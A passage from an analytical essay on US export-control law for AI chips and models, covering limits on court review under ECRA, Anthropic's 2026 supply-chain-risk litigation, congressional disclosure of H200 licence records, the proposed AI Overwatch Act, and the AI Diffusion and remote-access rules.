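Two exceptions concern civil penalties. A company can therefore have a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it, but not if BIS refuses it a licence, even when the refusal costs the company much more than a fine would.

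Losing court review matters more than losing the rulemaking provisions, because the APA already exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. In an ordinary APA case, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation. If BIS had ignored the Singaporean company's new register, the company would have a good chance of winning on that claim, but ECRA prevents it from bringing one.

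Congress put a similar exemption in the 1979 export statute, as the U.S. Code's *§2412. Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002) records. A study published by the National Academies Press described that statute as the only major export law to exempt the Commerce Department from APA review, so regulating exports does not in itself call for such an exemption.

A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, as Ralls did over its wind farms. It can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

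### How narrow an ultra vires claim is

Esquel made the second argument, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). Judge Gregory Katsas set out what a company has to show:

- Congress barred review only by implication, not in express words.
- The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

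Esquel failed on the last of these. ECRA tells the Commerce Secretary to list foreign parties that threaten certain interests. The provision it refers to mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights, so Esquel argued that BIS couldn't list a company for forced labour. Katsas replied that a catch-all clause lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, and that the Act elsewhere names human rights as a purpose of export controls. He concluded that Congress had not prohibited such listings. That reading is reasonable, and Esquel might well have lost this point under the APA too.

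Changji's other argument, that BIS had broken its own regulations, is more relevant to a refused licence applicant. The EAR allow BIS to list a company only on "specific and articulable facts", and BIS had published little more than a statement that Changji used forced labour. Katsas doubted that an agency could ever exceed its powers by breaking its own regulations. Even if it could, he said, judges in such a case should not check whether the facts supported the decision, because that would restore the review Congress had removed.

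He also applied extra deference because the case involved foreign policy. Quoting an earlier judgment, he compared the claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In 2025 the Supreme Court used the same comparison when it rejected Texas's ultra vires challenge to a licence for storing nuclear waste.

The gap between this standard and ordinary review has probably grown since *Esquel*. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges in an APA case now decide for themselves what the statute means, while a company suing under ECRA still has to show an extreme error.

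A few claims might meet that standard. For example, ECRA's ban on charging for licences is a specific prohibition, so a company required to hand over a share of its revenue could rely on it. But a company that has just received a valuable licence has little reason to sue over its price.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would have been harder to challenge. The military-intelligence rule is a regulation, so after *Esquel* the objection that Lutnick had stretched the rule to cover the whole world would probably have failed, however convincing it was. The argument that Commerce skipped steps ECRA requires for emerging technologies would have been more promising, because those steps are in the statute. Anthropic would still have had to show that they were mandatory for an interim order.

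Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* raised a different objection, that Lutnick almost certainly acted before the government had a test for deciding which models were dangerous enough to need special treatment. President Trump had given agencies 60 days to develop that classified test, and the order came only ten days later. This is a fair criticism of the policy but a weak basis for an ultra vires claim, because Trump's instruction was not a limit set by Congress. Forecast International also warned that judges give the government leeway on security, and that Anthropic's chief executive had recently said the government should be able to block dangerous models.

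### Encryption and the First Amendment

An American developer may have a better chance with a constitutional challenge. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled the export of encryption software and counted posting it on the internet as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code so that other researchers could discuss it. The government told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

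In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The Supreme Court had allowed officials to license speech only under strict conditions, including a short deadline and prompt review by a court. The panel found that the EAR met neither condition. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for cases that reached the President, and applicants couldn't get the decision reviewed in court.

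Chip exporters still face much the same system, with broad discretion, no deadline for the President and no ordinary court review. Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June 2026 order, made a similar complaint when he called it a "standardless" letter. He had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic in another case.

The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* thought source code was mainly a tool, and that someone who exports an encryption program is usually supplying a way to encrypt messages, with the ideas in it secondary. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules on published source code in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled. The opinion therefore does not bind other courts, though they can still find its reasoning persuasive.

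Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The government said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing a program but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But since code also makes computers do things, the government could restrict it to serve an important interest, as long as it did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether Junger should win, and sent the case back for a judge to consider the new export rules.

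These cases would help an American researcher who wanted to publish the source code of a safety tool. They would help a developer less if it wanted to publish model weights, because the *Bernstein* dissent applies more strongly to billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. Users of a hosted model such as Fable 5 receive text and could argue that the government was restricting what they read, but neither court considered anything like this. The cases would hardly help Nvidia, because the H200 is hardware rather than speech.

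It is also unclear how much the lawsuits changed. Software companies had been lobbying against the encryption rules for years, and foreign firms were already selling strong encryption. The government might have relaxed the rules in 2000 even if Bernstein had never sued.

### What happened when courts could review the Pentagon

The Pentagon also labels companies as security risks, but under statutes that don't remove court review. Its cases are therefore a useful guide to what judges might do with licensing decisions.

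In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given the company's founder. In March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, temporarily blocked the listing. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other business people had received the same award. Neither the investment plans nor the award showed that Xiaomi had the military links the statute required. The Pentagon agreed in May to take Xiaomi off the list.

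Xiaomi and Changji, both Chinese companies, complained that an agency had given weak reasons for listing them. Judge Contreras could review the reasons for listing Xiaomi, and they turned out to be poor. The judges in *Esquel* could not review the reasons for listing Changji, so the public still doesn't know whether BIS had good evidence.

Companies that can challenge a decision in court may still lose. In 2025 another federal judge upheld the Pentagon's listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai under a newer statute. He rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing DJI but found the others were enough.

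Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most recent test. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and the company refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate statutes and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

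Anthropic challenged one designation in California and won on most points. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand and had acted arbitrarily. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The memorandum relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the Pentagon had installed them. The government had backed away from that claim by the time of the ruling.

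Judge Rita Lin also concluded from officials' behavior that they did not really fear sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model, and afterward the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from someone else.

Anthropic won on the APA, free speech and due process but lost its separate claim that the government had acted ultra vires. That claim was about the separation of powers, so it was not identical to Esquel's, but it was the only kind of statutory claim that ECRA would have left Anthropic.

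The challenge to the second designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, as the statute behind it requires. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation. Katsas, who also wrote *Esquel*, wrote that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block uses the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought they made no difference under this statute.

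Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority also treated the Pentagon's procedural shortcuts as harmless, because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes that wording from Anthropic's request for a rehearing. This reasoning is uncomfortable because an official who has made up his mind can always say that a hearing would have changed nothing. In the majority's defence, Anthropic knew much more about the government's complaint than Ralls had, since its chief executive had spent three months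 exchanging emails with a senior Pentagon official about the disputed contract terms.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, although three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

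For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction against one designation, but the other remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with the one still in force.

### Whether review puts judges in charge of security

The usual objection to review is that judges know too little about security and would end up making policy. The D.C. Circuit raised a version of this objection in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation during the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

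Judges have been more modest than the objection suggests.

| Case | What the court examined | Result | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | The fairness of the licensing system | Exporter won, then the court withdrew the opinion | Write rules with deadlines and court review |
| *Junger* | Whether the First Amendment protects code | Sent back to a lower court | Defend its new rules |
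| Xiaomi | Evidence for the listing | Company won a temporary order | List the company again on better evidence |
| *Esquel* | Only whether BIS broke a clear prohibition | Government won | Keep the company on the list |
| Anthropic in California | Evidence, procedure and motive | Company won on most points | Buy from another supplier |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Evidence, procedure and motive | Government won | Keep the designation |

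None of these courts ordered the government to license an export or buy a product. When the government lost, the judges objected to weak evidence, unfair procedure or an improper motive. Officials could usually have avoided these objections by preparing a better case before they acted.

Lin's ruling comes closest to supporting the objection, because she decided that the government did not believe its own security claim. But she based this on what officials had said and done, and did not estimate for herself how dangerous Anthropic was. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that she gave too little weight to the Pentagon's need for a reliable supplier. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also agreed with her that the government can't end judicial review just by mentioning national security.

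The conflicting Anthropic rulings are a better argument against review. Two courts considered the same dispute within a month of each other and reached opposite results, which leaves contractors with confusing rules. Much of the confusion comes from Hegseth's use of two statutes with different definitions and different routes to court. Congress could avoid this problem in a safety regime by writing one standard and sending every challenge to one court.

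Secret evidence need not prevent a court from reviewing a licensing decision. Under Part 756, if a court reviews a BIS decision, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. But the provision does not give anyone a right to review, and ECRA mostly prevents the lawsuits in which this procedure would be used.

Court review also tends to be slow. Anthropic sued in March and got its final ruling in California in late August, although Lin issued a temporary injunction earlier. Lutnick's export order lasted only 18 days. A judge can suspend an order within days, but only if the company shows that it will probably win. Under ECRA, Anthropic would have had to show this for a constitutional or ultra vires claim.

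## Whether disclosure to Congress is enough

Because ECRA keeps most licensing decisions out of court, Congress is the main check on BIS from outside the executive branch. Its members can read files that the public can't, question officials, change the law, and object to a decision that is lawful but unwise. Voters can elect members to judge intelligence reports that they can't judge themselves. On this view, BIS can keep its decisions from the public as long as it shows them to Congress.

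Since December 2025, legislators have worked to oversee export licensing for AI chips. They have requested licensing files, questioned officials and executives, published some of the records, and drafted a bill that would require BIS to notify them before it approves a sale.

### Requests and annual reports

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. On 22 December Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask for the files. Meeks was the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Warren was the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in the Senate. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025), ECRA entitled them to applications, approvals, conditions and the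 evidence behind each decision. They gave BIS until 12 January to respond and asked for a briefing before it approved any H200 licence.

As minority members, both could demand the files but not publish what companies had submitted in confidence. A minority member who finds a bad decision in the files can't tell voters the details without the majority's help, and a majority from the president's party will often be reluctant to embarrass him.

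A legislator also has to know what to ask for. Congress tried to solve that problem in August 2025 with the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which makes BIS report to the same two committees every year without a request. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that it covers applications to supply parties on the Entity List, or on BIS's separate list of military end users, in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For each application, BIS must give:

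- the applicant's name
- the item and its code on the control list
- the end user's name and location
- the value of the exports
- BIS's decision
- the date of the application

BIS must also give the date, place and result of any checks it made on end users, and totals for all the applications covered. The public may see only the totals unless a full committee votes to release more. BIS can leave out anything that might jeopardise an investigation.

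A committee can learn from an entry like this whom to ask about, but not the conditions, the other agencies' views or the reasons. The law also covers AI chips poorly. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but being on that list doesn't bring an application into BIS's report. The law doesn't cover exports to an ordinary data centre in Singapore. It also doesn't cover a letter such as the one Lutnick sent Anthropic, because Anthropic had not applied for anything.

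### The release of 19 November 2026

The figures that reached the public came from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, three months before the first annual report was due. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published it on 19 November, along with details of individual applications. The committee said its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had "exercised his authorities". According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the full committee voted for the release that day on the grounds that secrecy was against the national interest.

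A Republican-led committee published records that were awkward for a Republican administration, and Arab News, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the release. People who trust congressional oversight can fairly count this in its favour.

Companies had asked to send 3,444,160 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications. The exact totals appear in *House panel releases records* (2026) from J News Network, an automated news site, and they match the rounded figures in other reports.

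| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | Not given |

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. That share counts all four named buyers, but only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. Counting Tencent alone, the share is about 17 percent. BIS had some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon added them in February and then withdrew the listing, Business Today reports.

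BIS may also have applied a criterion it never published. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that half of Tencent's 150,000 chips came from Nvidia and half from AMD, while all of Alibaba's 75,000 came from Nvidia. These three amounts of 75,000 suggest a limit on how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, but the January 2026 rule contains no such limit. A limit would explain why Alibaba got so few of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, even if BIS had no particular suspicion of Alibaba.

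It would also cast doubt on Business Today's statement that Tencent got everything it asked for. J News Network describes Nvidia's application of 19 December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. BIS might have cut that request, or Nvidia might have replaced it with a smaller one. If there was a ceiling, BIS could have told every applicant about it without exposing an intelligence source.

### Approved chips and shipped chips

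The May records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

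Sales then grew, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including those it had licences for. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead thought sales had been low because Beijing had not authorised imports. The approvals are the right figure for judging BIS because they show what it was willing to allow, but they greatly overstate how much computing power China gained.

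BIS replied that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals, and that several agencies take part in each decision. The Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in the January rule. AMD said it complied with US export law. Nvidia said its shipments were legal and authorised, and that BIS had approved limited volumes under strict conditions after a process lasting more than half a year. That length is a little hard to match with the records, which run from December to 11 May, but Nvidia may have counted later approvals or talks held before it applied.

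### What outsiders could check

The applications named the companies that would install the chips, and those names were more useful than the totals. The committee noted in its summary that public reports had already raised questions about three of them: Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres. According to RedState, New York Times reporters had found that the offices Maginfra and New Matrix listed were empty. They also found that two of New Matrix's owners had links to a company that the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2024, and that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, a blacklisted server maker.

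The release connected these findings to Nvidia's licences. It also showed that Nvidia and AMD had themselves rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Anyone can now compare those applications with the May 2025 guidance in which BIS told companies to look out for empty offices and new customers placing large orders.

In another application, dated 6 April, Nvidia sought to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, which The New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies had traced to a Chinese group that also owns 80 percent of a maker of radar and missile components. The "low" rating could have been correct in a narrow sense, since diversion means that chips go somewhere other than the named buyer. The risk here was that the chips would stay with the named buyer, inside a group that supplies the Chinese military. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200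 to Lettall and won't.

None of this proves that BIS missed anything. It may have known about these companies and required other installers. Press accounts differ on whether Mast said BIS had approved sales involving Maginfra and New Matrix or only that it would be worrying if it had. But BIS and the committees had been able to read the applications for months, and outsiders were the ones who visited the offices. Reporters, researchers and competitors know things that a licensing officer or a congressional aide doesn't, and they can contribute only if they know which companies to look at.

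Outsiders still couldn't check BIS's judgement. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved about one chip in four and concluded that it wasn't approving everything "willy nilly". McGuire looked at the same records and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. BIS might have arrived at a quarter by screening carefully, or by applying a ceiling to everyone without much screening. Its reasons would show which it did, but the published summary doesn't include them.

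### The December interviews

The House committee questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. To help Kessler, Teter showed the conditions to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several US agencies. Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix for the sales.

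The summary is the Republican majority's selection from a long interview, and it doesn't give Kessler's side. Asking buyers whether a condition is workable is also normal for agencies that use public notice and comment, but ECRA exempts BIS from that procedure. If the committee's account is right, some of the buyers BIS had most reason to distrust commented on a draft that the American public had no chance to see. This weakens the argument that BIS keeps its criteria secret to stop such buyers from adapting to them.

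Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had answered the committee's questions the day before. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks says Huang now accepts that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China. According to Meeks, Huang also said that the administration had asked Nvidia to donate to the White House ballroom, and that the company did so shortly before the government allowed H200 sales. The timing doesn't show that the donation affected the decision, but an unexplained approval so soon after a donation attracts suspicion, which BIS could reduce by publishing its reasons.

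Meeks still wanted to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its security concerns and "carefully vet and reject" H200 applications. He assumed that the vetting was poor, and he is a political opponent of the administration. Even so, he was still asking almost a year after invoking ECRA's broadest right to information. A committee can get thousands of pages and still not find out how officials weighed the risk, especially if they did so in conversation. Licence files might also never record pressure on staff to approve applications quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

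### What publication cost

On the day of the release, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent and AMD's 7.7 percent. But the Nasdaq also fell 2.2 percent, and two reports connected to a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) had criticised AMD's links to China. It's hard to say how much the licensing records contributed to either company's fall.

The release did expose the kind of information that the confidentiality clause protects. Nvidia and AMD could each see how many chips the other had permission to sell to Tencent, and Chinese companies could compare their allocations. This mattered less than it would have in a busy market, because Nvidia had already stopped shipping. Front companies may also change their names in response, but the press had already identified the main ones.

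The more serious harm would be that exporters became less candid, which would take months or years to show. But secrecy hadn't made these exporters noticeably frank about the risk of diversion, the question that matters most. They had every reason to expect confidentiality when they applied, and every one of them still wrote that the risk was "low".

### Thirty days' notice under the AI Overwatch Act

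The November release came six months after the records it disclosed. The AI Overwatch Act would instead involve Congress before BIS approves a sale. The most detailed text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), proposed in June, though Congress may pass something slightly different.

Under that text, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced AI chips to a company based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or owned by a parent there. The period would be 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. BIS would also have to certify that:

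- the government has no information that the buyer supports, or will support, its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American users
- it will not harm America's lead in total computing power
- it will not harm national security

The committees would also receive the analysis behind each certification, which is much more reasoning than Congress gets in a standard notice of an arms sale. The condition about military support would work as a published criterion, since BIS could hardly certify that Tencent meets it while the Pentagon lists the company.

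Congress could stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president can veto a joint resolution, and a president whose officials had proposed the sale probably would. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress could therefore use the notice period mainly to negotiate with the administration or embarrass it. Any embarrassment would be limited, because the resolution could name only the buyer and the type and quantity of chips, and the text doesn't provide for a public notice.

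Parts of the bill would make the rules themselves clearer. It would put into statute the thresholds above which BIS must refuse a licence, such as a TPP of 21,000. It would also cover chips with high memory or link bandwidth, so a chip like the H20 would need a licence under a public law instead of a private letter. BIS would have to consult the public on security standards for American companies that want to run chips abroad without individual licences, and then publish those standards.

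Mast compares the bill to the rules for arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, despite opposition from Trump's adviser David Sacks. Republican Darrell Issa, the only member to vote present, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review to come at the start of an application so that it wouldn't delay production. The workload looks manageable. BIS approved 21 applications in a little over five months, so at that rate the committees would have about four under review at any time.

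Jim Banks, the Senate sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

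### Refused applicants and foreign buyers

All this oversight concerns approvals. The June text of the AI Overwatch Act would leave applicants with less protection against refusal. It would cancel existing licences for these chips and make BIS deny every new application within one business day, until two weeks after the government had sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. BIS could not examine an application properly in a day, and would not need to, because it would have to deny the application anyway.

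The different routes to Congress cover very different decisions.

| Decision | Annual report | AI Overwatch Act | Request by a chair or senior minority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS approves chips for Huawei, which is on the Entity List | Yes, afterwards | Yes, 30 days before | Yes |
| BIS approves chips for Tencent | Not because of the Pentagon's list | Yes, 30 days before | Yes |
| BIS refuses chips for a Singaporean data centre | No | No | Yes |
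| BIS restricts an American model by letter | No | No | Probably |

The refusal and the letter would be disclosed to Congress only if a legislator heard about the problem and cared enough to ask. A large American company can usually arrange that. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier chip bill. A university laboratory that can't get 50 chips might persuade its local representative to write a letter, which BIS could answer privately. The Singaporean data centre has no representative in Congress. Its best hope is that the American seller complains on its behalf, but the seller may prefer to find another customer.

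Even a sympathetic committee couldn't order BIS to grant a licence. It could hold a hearing, but that can be slow. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick had lifted the order two weeks before Kessler testified about it. Congress could pass a law for one company, but it would rarely have time to do so.

Disclosure can also harm foreign companies that have had no chance to respond. Mast publicly called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies." Reporters found strong evidence against them, and neither company replied to CNBC's questions. But if a committee named an honest installer by mistake, the company would have no way under ECRA to see the file or correct the record, and the Constitution would bar it from suing members of Congress for what they said in committee. The company would be better off with a private letter from BIS that explained the concern and gave it 20 days to reply.

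Oversight will probably become more active in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. They will then control the committees that can publish licensing records, and they have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports. This scrutiny will probably make BIS more cautious about approvals, but it will do little for a company that BIS has wrongly refused a license.

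## What allied governments and foreign buyers are told

A foreign data centre can turn to its own government, which can complain to Washington or tighten its own export controls until BIS is satisfied. Both are easier if that government knows what standard BIS applies.

Two American chip rules have reached allied buyers since the start of 2025. BIS never enforced the first, the AI Diffusion Rule, and replaced it in November 2026 with the second, on remote access to data centres.

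### Eighteen favoured countries and quotas for most others

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to the buyer's country:

- Companies from 18 named partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence once they had certified how they would use the chips.
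- The strict controls on China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed as they were.
- Buyers in the rest of the world could place small orders freely. Larger ones needed a licence and counted towards a national quota that ran to the end of 2027.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, the quota was 50,000 chips per country. That is about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) if the chips were H100s. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States, so it knew its limit and one way to raise it.

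BIS also published two tests for the favoured group. A government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests it shared with Washington. A government can work towards meeting the first test, but the second is close to a judgement of how good an ally the country is. BIS did not explain why Belgium passed and Portugal, another founding member of NATO, did not.

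Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, which would have caused problems inside its single market. A data centre in Berlin with a Polish parent would not have qualified for the German exemption. A German-owned one would have had to certify that it would not rent a Polish developer enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controlled, unless BIS gave permission.

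Companies could also qualify for better treatment. *New BIS License Types*, a US government notice, describes a "universal" status that let a data-centre owner build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single authorisation. The company had to come from the United States or one of the 18 partners, and keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing in those countries and no more than 7 percent in any other country. A separate "national" status let other companies exceed their country's quota if they met published security conditions. A company with neither status could still apply for ordinary licences.

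BIS gave companies four months to read the rule and comment before they had to comply, citing ECRA's instruction that its rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". It also held an online public briefing on 15 January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and the rule received 67 comments (Federal Register, 2025). But chips shipped from 13 January already counted towards the quotas, so a country could use up part of its allowance while its government was still disputing its size.

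On the day the rule was released, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about its restrictions on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's digital minister also criticised the rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

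Publishing the ranking offended friendly countries near the bottom, which defenders of confidentiality can cite as evidence. But Poland would have learned its status anyway when its companies started to need licences, and publication let it object before it had lost any chips. It is hard to judge how much the objections mattered, because Nvidia was also lobbying against the rule and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's work.

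### A shorter rule with less notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains.

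| | Rule of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS published | Country groups, quotas, and security conditions for approved data centres | A limit of 12 million TPP for restricted customers, five named countries and some exemptions |
| How it chose countries | Two stated tests | A finding that the risk of diversion was unusually high |
| Which firms it trusted | Data centres that met the conditions | In the five countries, companies with an American parent |
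| When the public could comment | After the formal start date, but before anyone had to comply | After companies had to comply |
| What a refused buyer can do | Apply for another status or an ordinary licence | Appeal within Commerce if it was the applicant, or ask the seller to appeal |

The later rule covers fewer countries, and most allied buyers need no licence unless they serve companies from China or other embargoed countries. The rule is much better for those buyers, but BIS gives less guidance to the buyers it does cover. BIS says that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", without giving a test that their governments could try to pass. The factors BIS will consider for each licence, such as how well the country enforces its own controls, are a better guide.

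The Commerce Secretary may also add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the wording would let him do it without consulting the State Department. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. It does not explain in its summary of the rule how much policing would be enough to avoid these measures.

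Malaysia started tightening its controls before the November rule appeared. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips from its territory. In the week before the rule, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia was still among the five. It may have acted too late, or BIS may have wanted something else. A published test would have helped Malaysia find out which.

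Under the rule, a factory that makes certain advanced chips needs a licence to ship them unless BIS has "approved" or "authorized" the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so Israeli designers that BIS had not already approved faced immediate disruption. A consultation before the rule took effect would have given them time to apply for approval.

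### A thousand H100s in France

Suppose a French company runs a data centre with 1,000 H100s. France is not one of the five countries, so whether a licence is needed depends on the customers. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,830, which gives

$$1{,}000 \times 15{,}830 \approx 15.8 \text{ million TPP}$$

If Chinese companies rent the whole data centre, the total is about 32 percent above the 12 million limit. They could rent at most 758 of the chips without crossing it.

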